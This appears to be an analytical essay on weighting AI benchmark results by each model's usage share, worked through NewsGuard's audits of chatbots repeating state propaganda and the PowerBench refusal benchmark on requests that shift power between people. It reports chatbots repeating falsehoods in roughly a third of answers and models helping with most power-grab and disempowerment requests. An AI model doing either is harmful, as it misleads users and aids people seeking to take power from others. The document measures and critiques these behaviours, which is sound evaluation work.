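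OpenRouter is less representative of language model use than Aubakirova and colleagues suggest when they call it a "representative lens". Its data exclude questions typed into ChatGPT and requests from firms that buy access directly from OpenAI. Its customers are largely developers who want to compare or combine models, and they choose differently from the public. By late 2025 about a third of OpenRouter's tokens went to open-weight models, whereas DeepSeek, the best-known chatbot built on such a model, gets 3% to 4% of visits in the consumer figures. Even within OpenRouter, counting tokens gives more weight to customers who process long texts, like the firm with the document program in the example.

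Open-weight models also have download counts, mainly from the website Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models and warns that the count includes every request for a model's files, even those from bots and automated software tests. This inflates the counts of small models most. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

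The two sources rank open models differently. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, Meta's Llama models had 476 million, and DeepSeek's had far fewer. But in January 2026, DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens, 31.1%, and Llama had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads nevertheless correlate strongly with all other usage data. That correlation may be enough to show that Chinese open models overtook American ones, but it isn't enough for choosing weights. A set of weights that gives Llama zero and one that gives it the second-largest weight will produce different averages wherever Llama behaves unusually.

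Surveys can also cover apps and built-in assistants, because respondents can report any kind of use. Just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU told Eurostat in 2025 that they had used generative AI in the previous three months. The OECD found that its own estimates from web traffic correlated with Eurostat's across countries at 0.63, which is some evidence that both measure something real. But Eurostat asked whether people used AI at all, and weighting by use requires knowing which models they used and how often. People remember such details poorly, and may never have known which model a product ran.

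### Use that goes unrecorded and models that go untested

Much of the use that these sources miss happens inside other products. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, so its 1.5% share of web visits is a poor measure of how many people encounter it. *Cele mai folosite aplicații de inteligență artificială în 2026* reproduces a ranking that gave Meta AI 0.1% of American use in August 2026. The same summer, the American broadcaster NPR included Meta AI in a test of the six most commonly used chatbots in the country. Meta offers it inside its social networks, where trackers of websites and separate apps don't record its use.

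Search engines are probably the largest case. Google's AI-written summaries appear on 62% of American searches, according to the same report that gave Graphite's figures. These summaries may also behave differently from chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to the six chatbots and to three search engines that write summaries. The chatbots refuted the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The summaries did so less often, and Microsoft Bing's did so less than half the time. An average over chatbots, however carefully weighted, does not measure the AI text that people see above their search results.

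Counts of visits to Claude's website also exclude use by businesses that buy direct access to Claude under contract. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, puts sales of direct access at about 45% of revenue for Claude's developer.

Countries differ too much for one set of world shares to describe any of them. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank paper (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), estimates that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, drew 69% of its traffic from Europe, and several Chinese chatbots drew over 90% of theirs from China. The paper's traffic data are weakest for China because they depend on coverage of Google and include little from the Chinese search engine Baidu. A chatbot's behaviour can also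 vary with language. Desmarais cites a French newspaper's finding that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France's president and his wife 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. An average for French users therefore needs usage shares from France and test results in French.

Untested models raise a separate problem. Whatever its number of users, a model outside the panel has a weight of zero. Write c for coverage, the share of all use that goes to tested models. Then

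mean over all use = c × (weighted mean of tested models) + (1 − c) × (weighted mean of untested models)

The mean for the untested models is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%. If the tested models cover 95% of use and average 30%, the mean over all use is between 28.5% and 33.5%. If they average the same but cover only 60% of use, the range is 18% to 58%. Researchers who weight by use should therefore report coverage along with the mean, and specify what the coverage is a percentage of, because a panel of models can cover 97% of web visits to chatbots and still cover a small part of the AI-written text that people read.

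Coverage also differs between groups of people. NewsGuard's panel doesn't include Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. The OECD finds that users under 25 are much more likely to use Character.AI than any other chatbot in its comparison by age.

### NewsGuard's audit with other weights

NewsGuard first published scores for named chatbots in its August 2025 edition. It tested each chatbot on ten claims in three prompt styles, which gives 30 answers per chatbot. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reproduces eight of the ten chatbots' rates of false answers to two decimals, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less* gives the other two. Up to rounding, each rate corresponds to a whole number of false answers out of 30. The total is 105 false answers out of 300, which is exactly NewsGuard's 35%.

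The table below weights each chatbot by its share of web visits in September 2026, according to Similarweb. It leaves out DeepSeek, which NewsGuard didn't test in August 2025, and the remaining shares are rescaled to sum to 100%. Four of the tested chatbots don't appear in the traffic ranking, so they get no weight.

| Chatbot | False answers out of 30 | Rate | Weight | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
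| Pi | 17 | 56.7% | – | – |
| Perplexity | 14 | 46.7% | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40.0% | 58.9% | 23.6 |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40.0% | – | – |
| Copilot | 11 | 36.7% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| Le Chat | 11 | 36.7% | – | – |
| Grok | 10 | 33.3% | 2.4% | 0.8 |
| You.com | 10 | 33.3% | – | – |
| Gemini | 5 | 16.7% | 26.1% | 4.4 |
| Claude | 3 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0 |

Before rounding, the contributions sum to 30.7%. This is only an illustration, because it combines the audience of September 2026 with the behaviour of August 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. It doesn't estimate how often chatbots repeated falsehoods in September 2026.

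Weights from around the time of the audit give a higher figure. Similarweb's shares for roughly August 2025 were 74.0% for ChatGPT and 13.3% for Gemini, according to Aigazine. Infobae gives nearly the same shares for October, 71.8% and 13.6%, and adds 2.3% for Claude and a combined 11.4% for DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity. The weighted mean lies between 35% and 37% no matter how the 11.4% is split among those four. Weighting by web visits would therefore have changed NewsGuard's 35% by at most 2 points when it was published.

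A different share was more widely circulated at the time. Gulf News' *ChatGPT rules AI chatbots, grabs over 80% of users* reports that ChatGPT had 80.92% of chatbot traffic in August 2025, citing a website called TechGaged, but its headline describes this as a share of users. The number comes from StatCounter and measures clicks on links. Perplexity had 8.08% by that measure and Gemini only 2.19%, so weighting by these shares raises the mean to 39.6%, close to ChatGPT's own rate.

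| Source of the weights | ChatGPT's published share | Mean of the August 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | 35.0% |
| Clicks to websites, August 2025 (StatCounter) | 80.9% | 39.6% |
| Web visits, October 2025 (Similarweb) | 71.8% | 35% to 37% |
| Daily app users, December 2025 (Sensor Tower) | 78.5% | about 37% |
| Web visits, September 2026 (Similarweb) | 56.4% | 30.7% |
| Web and app sessions, July–September 2026 (Graphite) | 81.4% | 36.6% |
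| Clicks to websites, September 2026 (StatCounter) | 80.5% | 37.5% |

By Similarweb's count, the movement of users from October 2025 to September 2026 lowers the mean by about 5 points. But the three counts for late 2026 differ by almost 7 points, so someone could choose web visits to show that people are moving to more reliable chatbots, or app sessions, where ChatGPT still has four-fifths of the total, to show the opposite. App sessions are the better choice for a claim about people's encounters with chatbots, since most encounters seem to take place in apps, but they omit Copilot and Meta AI.

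StatCounter's later breakdown, in which links stopped sending a signal, would have changed the mean even more than the choice of source did. With ChatGPT at 5% and the other chatbots in their September proportions, the mean falls from 37.5% to 27.8% solely because of the lost signal.

The chatbots without a weight affect the mean less than one might expect. Adding DeepSeek to the web-visit calculation for September 2026 would give a mean of 29.7% if it had repeated none of the claims and 33.1% if it had repeated all of them. Meta AI's rate is 40%, the same as ChatGPT's, so giving it any weight would move the mean towards that figure. If it accounted for a fifth of all use, the mean would rise from 30.7% to 32.6%.

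### When the average changes over time

A usage-weighted mean can change because models behave differently or because people move between them. Write w and y for a model's weight and result on the earlier date, and w′ and y′ for those on the later date. The change in the mean then splits exactly into two parts:

change in weighted mean = Σ ½(wᵢ + wᵢ′)(yᵢ′ − yᵢ) + Σ ½(yᵢ + yᵢ′)(wᵢ′ − wᵢ)

The first sum is the change within models, with each model's weight averaged over the two dates. The second is the effect of users moving between models, with each model's behaviour averaged over the two dates. Demographers use the same split to tell whether a country's death rate rose because people became less healthy or because the population grew older.

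In the opening example, models A, B and C receive 90%, 9% and 1% of requests and have compliance rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. A year later, A's rate has improved to 1%, but a fifth of all requests have moved from A to C. The usage-weighted mean rises from 3.0% to 0.70 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.21 × 30 = 7.9%. Using A's average share and rate over the two dates, the change within models is 0.80 × (−1) = −0.8 points and the movement of users adds 1.5 × (−0.20) + 30 × 0.20 = 5.7 points, for a total increase of 4.9 points. People receive more than twice as many harmful answers, even though no model got worse and the equal-weighted mean fell slightly.

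With equal weights and a fixed panel, the second sum is always zero, so if NewsGuard audited the same ten chatbots in both years, the whole rise from 18% to 35% came from changes in their individual rates. Among the chatbots with known earlier rates, Perplexity contributed most. It went from no false answers to 14 out of 30, which accounts for 4.7 of the 17 points, though it had a few per cent of web visits at most. Gemini's rise from about 7% to 17% added one point, and Claude and Le Chat didn't change. ChatGPT's earlier rate would determine how much the usage-weighted mean rose.

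Part of the change within chatbots came from their greater willingness to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they gave no answer to 31% of the questions in August 2024 and answered every one a year later. The rise in false answers from 18% to 35% is the relevant comparison for a claim about the falsehoods that people read. But people also got correct answers more often, since the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if a missing answer counts as a failure.

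The split also depends on whether the analyst tracks products or models. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) lists ChatGPT-4 in its panel, and the August panel contained ChatGPT-5. If the unit is the product, this replacement is a change within ChatGPT, but if the unit is the model, users moved from one model to another and the difference in results belongs in the second sum. The formula needs a result for each unit on both dates, which favours tracking products, because few models stay in use long enough.

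NewsGuard's audits are also hard to compare with one another because it chooses new claims each time. With missing answers counted as failures, the failure rate was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. These monthly swings of 10 to 15 points are nearly as large as the change over the year. They are too fast to reflect only changes in the chatbots, and the claims are harder in some months than in others.

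In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims somewhat more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The panel again included DeepSeek, which had been in the June 2025 panel but not the August one. With equal weights, adding an eleventh chatbot that never repeated a falsehood would have lowered August's 35% to 31.8%, so the new panel can't explain the whole difference. The averages don't show whether the rest came from better chatbots or easier claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) describes an audit of the same 11 chatbots, again with ten claims then circulating.

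Repeating the old claims wouldn't solve this. NewsGuard points out that fact-checks accumulate after a falsehood spreads and that chatbots then cite them, so an old claim becomes easier even for a chatbot that hasn't improved. A better comparison would test old and new versions of each chatbot on the same fresh claims in the same week, where the old versions are still available. It would also require a published rate for each chatbot, because readers can't apply their own weights if they have only the average. NewsGuard usually publishes only the average, though the August 2025 edition was an exception.

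## A worked case: refusal rates of 24 models weighted by their traffic

Martorell and colleagues publish the refusal rate and traffic share of each of the 24 models in PowerBench, so readers can apply their own weights.

### How PowerBench works

Martorell and colleagues define power as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want. In each test request, a user describes a situation and asks for help in about 100 words. The requests that shift power come in three types, with 192 of each. In a self-empowerment request, the user would gain power and nobody would lose any. In a disempowerment request, someone else would lose power and the user would gain none. In a power grab, the user would gain exactly the power that someone else would lose. In one power grab, a recent graduate wants to be the only official deciding the terms of a national archive, which its contributors now decide by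 vote.

The requests never mention a method, so the method can't be the reason a model refuses. Another 192 requests, used as a control set, involve no shift in power but cover subjects that assistants often avoid, such as taking more than a prescribed dose of medicine.

The researchers translated the English requests into seven other languages, rewrote them with 18 combinations of nationalities, and made a version in which the user is an AI agent, a program that acts on its own. The refusal rates below cover only the English originals, which don't state anyone's nationality.

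Another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged every answer. It recorded a refusal if nothing in the answer significantly advanced the user's goal, so a warning followed by help did not count as a refusal. The judge agreed with the majority human label on 88% of 60 English answers that people had also labelled.

Each model's usage weight is its share of the requests that OpenRouter sent to the 24 models from 18 August to 16 September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has 40.0% of the weight, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is second with 9.0%. The weights of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo both round to 0.0%, so their results hardly affect a usage-weighted mean. The weights are as concentrated as they would be if 5.3 models shared the traffic equally.

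### Refusal rates with three sets of weights

The 24 refusal rates for power-shifting requests sum to 329.9, and dividing by 24 gives an equal-weighted mean of 13.7%. The table shows this calculation and the usage-weighted one for the five models with the most traffic and for xAI's Grok 4.3, which has the highest refusal rate. The contributions and averages are calculated from the published rates and shares, which are rounded to one decimal place.

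| Model | Traffic share | Refusal rate | Contribution with equal weights, in points | Contribution with usage weights, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0% | 7.6% | 0.32 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6% | 3.1% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Hy3 | 7.0% | 19.8% | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 20.8% | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.1% | 35.1% | 1.46 | 0.39 |
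| Other 18 models | 29.7% | 13.5% on average | 10.10 | 4.11 |
| Total | 100% | | 13.75 | 10.42 |

The usage-weighted mean is thus about 10.4%. Giving each of the 16 developers equal weight, split evenly among its models, instead raises the average above the unweighted mean, to 15.2%. The combined weight of Google's two models, which refuse 2.05% of requests on average, falls from 2/24 to 1/16, and that of OpenAI's three models, which average 8.1%, falls from 3/24 to 1/16. Grok 4.3 is xAI's only model on the panel, so its weight rises from 1/24 to 1/16.

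The identity from the three-model example also gives the gap between the equal-weighted mean refusal rate of 13.75% and the usage-weighted mean of 10.42%. Across the 24 models, the correlation between traffic and refusal rate is −0.249, the standard deviation of the weights is 1.88 times their mean, and the standard deviation of the refusal rates is 7.11 points. Multiplying −0.249, 1.88 and 7.11 gives −3.33 points, which is the difference between the two means.

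The correlation between traffic and refusal rate is weak, at −0.25, but traffic is so uneven that weighting by it lowers the mean refusal rate by almost a quarter. Most of the drop comes from Luna, which has 35.8 percentage points more weight than it would have with equal weights and a refusal rate 6.1 points below the equal-weighted mean. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 2.2 points, about two-thirds of the total.

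The drop is uneven across types of request:

| Requests | Equal weight per model | Equal weight per developer | Usage weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Power grabs | 23.6% | 25.2% | 19.7% |
| All three | 13.7% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Control | 20.3% | 20.9% | 17.8% |

Weighting by usage lowers the average refusal rate by more than a third for disempowerment requests but by only a sixth for power-grab requests. Luna refuses 3.1% of disempowerment requests and 18.2% of power-grab requests.

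This difference strengthens one of the paper's findings. Martorell and colleagues reason that if models refused power grabs only because the user gains power or because someone else loses it, their refusal rate for power grabs could not exceed the sum of the other two rates. It exceeds that sum by 6.0 points with equal weights and by 8.1 points with usage weights. Four of the 24 models show no such excess, so other weights could reverse the result.

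Usage weights also widen the gap between American and Chinese models. With equal weights, the American models refuse 12.1% of power-shifting requests and the Chinese models 15.4%. Weighted by traffic within each group, the figures are 7.9% and 17.5%. The paper's test doesn't detect a difference (p = 0.067), but it treats the models as a sample from a wider population, while the usage-weighted gap of nearly 10 points describes the traffic of these 24 models. Luna alone handles 54% of the American models' traffic.

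The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of weights. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, graded five of the models and found that they refused 12.0% of the English power-shifting requests, while the first judge found 16.0%. The judges agreed least about Luna, which refuses least of the five, so the usage-weighted mean depends most on a model whose refusals are relatively hard to classify. Switching to the second judge would affect the measured refusal rate more than the comparisons between versions of a request, since both judges found a change in the same direction in 71 of the 75 power-grab comparisons that the researchers checked.

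### From refusal rates to effects

Most of PowerBench's findings are about effects, such as how much more often models refuse when the user is an AI agent. Solon and colleagues treat descriptions and effects as separate problems. A researcher describing a population should weight the sample if it would not otherwise represent that population. The usage-weighted refusal rate describes a population, in this case the panel's traffic.

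"What Are We Weighting For?" discusses three possible reasons to weight when estimating causal effects. Two of them don't justify traffic weights here. One is to correct for a sample whose selection is related to the outcome, but traffic shares are not selection probabilities. The other is to improve precision, since an average over many people is often less noisy than an average over few. But Luna and Nova 2 Lite answered the same number of test requests, so Luna's popularity doesn't make its refusal rate more precise.

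The remaining reason is that effects differ between units, and a researcher may want a particular average of those effects. The next table gives PowerBench's odds ratios with equal weights and with usage weights. An odds ratio above 1 means models refuse more in the first condition named.

| Comparison | Weights | Self-empowerment | Disempowerment | Power grabs | All three | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
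| Target on the US side, against target on the Chinese side | Equal | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| | Usage | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| AI agent as user, against human | Equal | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| | Usage | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| Hindi, against English | Equal | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.25 | – |
| | Usage | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.31 | 1.40 | – |

The finding about AI agents changes least between the two sets of weights. With either set, models refuse agents more often than they refuse humans for every type of request, and the odds ratio for all power-shifting requests is 1.51.

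The nationality comparison compares Americans with Chinese people, and citizens of US allies with citizens of China's allies. The target is the person or group whose power is at stake. With both sets of weights, models are more willing to help when the US side would lose power than when the Chinese side would, and usage weights enlarge this bias. For disempowerment requests, the odds of refusal are 9% lower for a US-side target with equal weights and 16% lower with usage weights. The bias is small in percentage points. With equal weights, refusal rates for the two sides differ by at most 1.7 points for any type of request.

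Weighting by usage changes the result for Hindi most. For disempowerment requests, the odds of refusal are 28% higher in Hindi than in English with equal weights and 65% higher with usage weights. Luna refuses 7.6% of power-shifting requests in English and 15.3% in Hindi, an odds ratio of about 2.2. Without Luna, the difference between Hindi and English largely disappears for disempowerment and power grabs.

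"Models refuse more in Hindi" is therefore a poor summary of the usage-weighted result. Luna refuses least in English, but Grok 4.3 and Tencent's Hy3 refuse more in English than in any of the other seven languages. Solon and colleagues advise studying such differences, partly because an average can't otherwise be applied to a new setting. If half of Luna's traffic moved to Grok, the earlier average effect of Hindi would no longer describe the traffic, but the separate results for Luna and Grok would still be usable.

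One way to follow this advice is to estimate a separate effect for each group before choosing weights. *Tools of the trade*, a World Bank blog post about the work of Solon and colleagues, recommends a regression that lets the effect vary with every recorded characteristic, where the data allow it. For a panel of AI models, this means estimating one effect per model. Readers can then average the effects with any weights, such as equal weights or traffic shares, and see when a single model determines the result.

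### Two odds ratios for the same answers

The paper's main results come from a mixed model, a type of regression that allows for differences between AI models and between requests. Comparing its odds ratios with the usage-weighted ones doesn't show the effect of weighting. For disempowerment, the odds ratio for a US-side target is 0.91 with equal weighting and 0.84 with usage weighting. The mixed model gives 0.83, so comparing it with the usage-weighted figure would make weighting appear to have almost no effect.

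The two calculations define the odds ratio differently. The equal-weighted figures in the table appear to compare average refusal rates. For disempowerment, models refuse humans 13.6% of the time and AI agents 19.9%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.58, close to the paper's 1.57. The mixed model gives 2.24 for the same comparison because it estimates how the odds change for a given request to a given model.

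An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose models refuse one request 10% of the time when a human sends it and 20% of the time when an agent does, and refuse a second request 80% and 90% of the time. The odds ratio for each request is 2.25. Averaged over the two requests, the refusal rate rises from 45% to 55%, an odds ratio of only 1.49.

In the mixed model, the bias against the US side is not significant for power grabs (q = 0.093, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests), but with usage weights it is (q = 0.007). The usage-weighted test treats the 24 models as fixed and only the requests as a sample, so its result applies to similar requests sent to these models with this traffic, not to other models. The lower q therefore doesn't show that weighting by traffic made the evidence stronger.

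### Weights that come with the method

Some statistical methods give models unequal weights that the researcher did not choose. The simplest is pooling, in which an analyst combines all the answers and calculates one rate, so each model's weight is its share of the answers. In PowerBench, pooling gives the equal-weighted mean refusal rate because every model answered the same requests.

Pooling the changes in verdict would be different. For each model, Martorell and colleagues count the requests that it refuses only from an AI agent, b, and those that it refuses only from a human, c. They measure the bias against agents as

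(b − c) / (b + c)

which is 1 if every change goes against the agent and 0 if the changes balance. They calculate this for each model and then average over models, so that each model counts once.

Suppose that one model changes its verdict on 4 requests, always against the agent, and another changes it on 96 requests, half in each direction. Their scores are 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. Pooling all 100 changes gives (52 − 48) / 100 = 0.04, because the second model has 96% of the weight. The average of 0.5 also has a weakness, because it gives half the weight to a model with only four changes. A model with no changes has no score and drops out of the average, as happened to one American model in the self-empowerment requests.

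Regression also adds weights of its own, which Solon and colleagues derive for an effect that differs between city and countryside. If π is the urban share of the population, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the explanatory variable in the city and the countryside, a regression weighted by population gives the urban effect a weight of

πσ₁² / (πσ₁² + (1 − π)σ₀²)

instead of π.

The same can happen in an analysis of real conversations with AI models. Suppose an analyst wants to know how request length affects refusal across two models, one of which receives 10% of the traffic. If that model's request lengths have four times the variance of the other's, its effect gets a weight of 0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.31, about three times its traffic share. The weight equals the traffic share when the variances are equal. PowerBench makes them equal in its comparisons by sending each model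 the same requests in the same versions.

Its mixed model still weights the AI models unequally, because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. A model that almost never refuses has few verdicts that can change, so it provides little information about an odds ratio. Roughly speaking, the mixed model gives each AI model a weight proportional to

1 / (τ² + vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the uncertainty (variance) of model i's own effect and τ² is the variance of the true effects between models.

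Suppose one model has three changes against the agent and one in its favour, and another has 75 against and 25 in favour. Both have an odds ratio of 3. On the logarithm of the odds ratio, vᵢ is 1/b + 1/c, which gives 1.33 for the first model and 0.053 for the second. If the true effect is the same in all models, τ² is zero and the second model gets 25 times the weight of the first. If τ² is 0.5, it gets 3.3 times the weight. The weights become more equal as the true effect varies more between models.

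Solon and colleagues discuss a similar case in research on divorce. Researchers had weighted states by population to make their estimates more precise, but equal weights gave standard errors about half as large for effects in the first eight years after a change in the law. A state's divorce rate varies partly for reasons that all its residents share, and a larger population doesn't average those out. When these shared causes dominate, a large state provides little more information than a small one.

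The mixed model's weights affect one PowerBench finding in particular. For power-shifting requests, the bias against AI agents seems to grow with a model's capability, measured by its average score on two exams. The odds ratio rises by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation of capability (q = 0.010). When Martorell and colleagues count every model equally and compare rankings, they find no significant relation for any type of request. They conclude that the finding comes mainly from models whose verdicts change often.

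The equal-weighted check doesn't refute the finding that more capable models are harder on agents, because it gives equal influence to models with very few verdict changes, whose scores are mostly noise. But it does show that the evidence comes mainly from models that change their verdicts often. Neither analysis weights models by their traffic. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, has the second-largest traffic share but can contribute little to the mixed model, because it refuses only 1.0% of power-shifting requests.

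### Where the test and the traffic differ

Test results weighted by traffic describe actual use only if the models behave the same way in the test as they do in use. Martorell and colleagues call their usage weights an imperfect proxy, partly because OpenRouter serves mostly developers, and consider their findings preliminary.

The mix of requests is one difference. The 10.4% average gives a third of the weight to each type of power-shifting request, because the researchers wrote equal numbers of them. If 90% of the power-shifting requests that people really send were for self-empowerment and 5% were of each other type, the usage-weighted refusal rate would be

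0.90 × 2.4 + 0.05 × 9.2 + 0.05 × 19.7 = 3.6%

If the models were weighted equally, this invented mix of requests would give an average refusal rate of 4.7%. The mix thus lowers the average far more than switching from equal weights to traffic shares does. The traffic shares also count requests for computer code or translation, not only those about power.

Luna has 40% of the weight in the Hindi average because it received 40% of requests in all languages combined. If people who write in Hindi mostly use other models, the usage-weighted odds ratio for Hindi doesn't describe what they encounter.

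The largest known difference is step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers switched off because studies of bias usually measure answers given without it. The traffic shares cover all requests, with or without reasoning, and many models reason by default.

Martorell and colleagues retested eight of the models with reasoning on. The odds of refusal fell to 0.31 times their value without reasoning at the first level of effort, and to 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused 20% of requests without reasoning would refuse about 7% at the first level and 5% at the second. Both ratios are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.11 to 0.88 and 0.08 to 0.54.

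The effect of reasoning also varied widely between models, so one correction factor can't be applied to all of them. At the second level, Grok 4.3's refusal rate for power grabs fell by 41 points, while the rates of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Thinking Machines' Inkling changed by at most one point. Grok's drop alone would lower the equal-weighted mean for power grabs by 1.7 points and the usage-weighted mean by 0.5. Reasoning could therefore change the gap between the two means as well as the means themselves.

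The eight models account for 28.7% of the panel's traffic and do not include Luna, which contributes 7.3 of the 19.7 percentage points in the usage-weighted refusal rate for power grabs. If reasoning affects Luna as it affects Terra, another model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, that contribution would hardly change. But if Luna refused no power-grab requests with reasoning on, the weighted rate would fall to 12.4% even if every other model stayed the same.

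## How much certainty a weighted average carries

A usage-weighted mean over many models can depend mostly on one of them. In PowerBench, GPT-5.6 Luna has 40% of the weight, so an error in measuring Luna's refusal rate moves the usage-weighted average almost ten times as much as it moves the equal-weighted one.

### The effective number of models

The usual measure of this concentration is the effective number of models, which comes from the work of the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose that each model's result contains an independent error with the same variance, σ². The weighted mean then has an error variance of

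σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

An equal-weighted mean of m models has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective number of models is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is n when n models have equal weights, and 1 when one model has all the weight. For models A, B and C, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it is 1 / (0.81 + 0.0081 + 0.0001) = 1.22. Averaging the three by usage therefore reduces error only slightly compared with testing A alone. The effective number also equals n / (1 + c²), where c is the coefficient of variation of the weights, here 1.206.

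Martorell and colleagues report an effective number of 5.3 for their 24 models, 3.0 for the 12 American ones and 6.5 for the 12 Chinese ones. Luna's squared weight, 0.16, makes up 85% of the sum of squares for all 24 models. As long as Luna has 40% of the weight, the effective number can't exceed 1 / 0.16 = 6.25, however many small models the researchers add.

NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots shows how concentrated weights make an average less precise. Each chatbot's rate of false answers comes from 30 answers. If those answers were independent, the equal-weighted mean of 35% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Weighting by web and app sessions gives ChatGPT 85% of the weight and reduces the effective number of chatbots to 1.4. The mean becomes 36.6%, and its standard error, under the same assumption, rises to 7.6 points. Both standard errors are probably too low, because each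 chatbot answered three questions about every claim.

The effective number depends only on the weights. If A, B and C all complied with 10% of harmful requests, it would still be 1.2, even though the choice of weights would not affect the average. The effective number also doesn't measure how much the researchers know. Leaving Luna out of PowerBench removes data but raises the effective number from 5.3 to 12.4, because the remaining weights are more even.

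### The result without the heaviest model

A more direct check is to leave out the heaviest model and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. Leaving out model k changes the mean by

wₖ / (1 − wₖ) × (mean − yₖ)

In the three-model example, leaving out A raises the mean from 3% to 12%, a change of 0.9 / 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 9 points. A's result is only 1 point from the mean, but leaving it out moves nearly all the weight to B, which is less cautious.

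Leaving out Luna raises PowerBench's usage-weighted refusal rate from 10.4% to 12.3%, a change of 0.4 / 0.6 × (10.4 − 7.6) = 1.9 points. Leaving out the next most influential model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, would change it by 0.9 points. With equal weights, Grok 4.3 is the most influential model, and leaving it out lowers the mean from 13.7% to 12.8%.

Martorell and colleagues repeated every usage-weighted analysis without Luna. The table below shows their odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first three rows can be calculated from their published rates and shares.

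| Result | Equal weights | Usage weights | Usage weights without Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, all power-shifting requests | 13.7% | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| Refusal rate, disempowerment | 14.5% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Excess of power grabs over the other two types combined | 6.0 points | 8.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Target on the US side against the Chinese side, all power-shifting requests | 0.96 | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.96) |
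| AI agent against human, all power-shifting requests | 1.51 | 1.51 (1.38 to 1.67) | 1.44 (1.34 to 1.55) |
| Hindi against English, disempowerment | 1.28 | 1.65 (1.37 to 1.99) | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) |
| Hindi against English, power grabs | 1.19 | 1.31 (1.12 to 1.54) | 1.06 (0.96 to 1.18) |

The nationality and AI-agent results hold when Luna is excluded. The gap between American and Chinese models also holds, since the American models' usage-weighted refusal rate rises only from 7.9% to 8.2%, and the Chinese models' rate is 17.5%. The Hindi results for disempowerment and power grabs don't hold. For disempowerment, the odds ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.05, and the two intervals don't overlap.

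Usage weights increase the excess only when Luna is included. Without Luna, as the third row shows, the excess is still 4.5 points, but that is less than with equal weights.

Martorell and colleagues nevertheless keep Luna in their main results. They argue that the imbalance in traffic was real during the month they studied, and that the usage-weighted analyses are meant to measure the biases of real traffic. An average without Luna wouldn't represent the platform's actual traffic, because it would omit the most popular model.

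One reason to leave Luna out is that readers are likely to take an average over 24 models as a claim about models in general. Luna's share is also specific to one platform and one month, and a new release could end its lead. Martorell and colleagues concede that a result may be unreliable when one model can affect it so heavily.

The first argument is better for a claim about that month's traffic, and the second for any claim about models in the plural.

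### Models as a sample and models as fixed

PowerBench's nationality effect, pooled over all three power-shifting types, shows how the same data can support two very different margins of error:

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | 0.91 | 0.81 to 1.02 | The models and the requests |
| Usage-weighted average | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | The requests only |

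The mixed model treats the 24 AI models as a sample. Its interval accounts for how much the average bias might differ in another 24 models of the same kind. Since the interval includes 1, the data don't rule out that such models have no bias on average.

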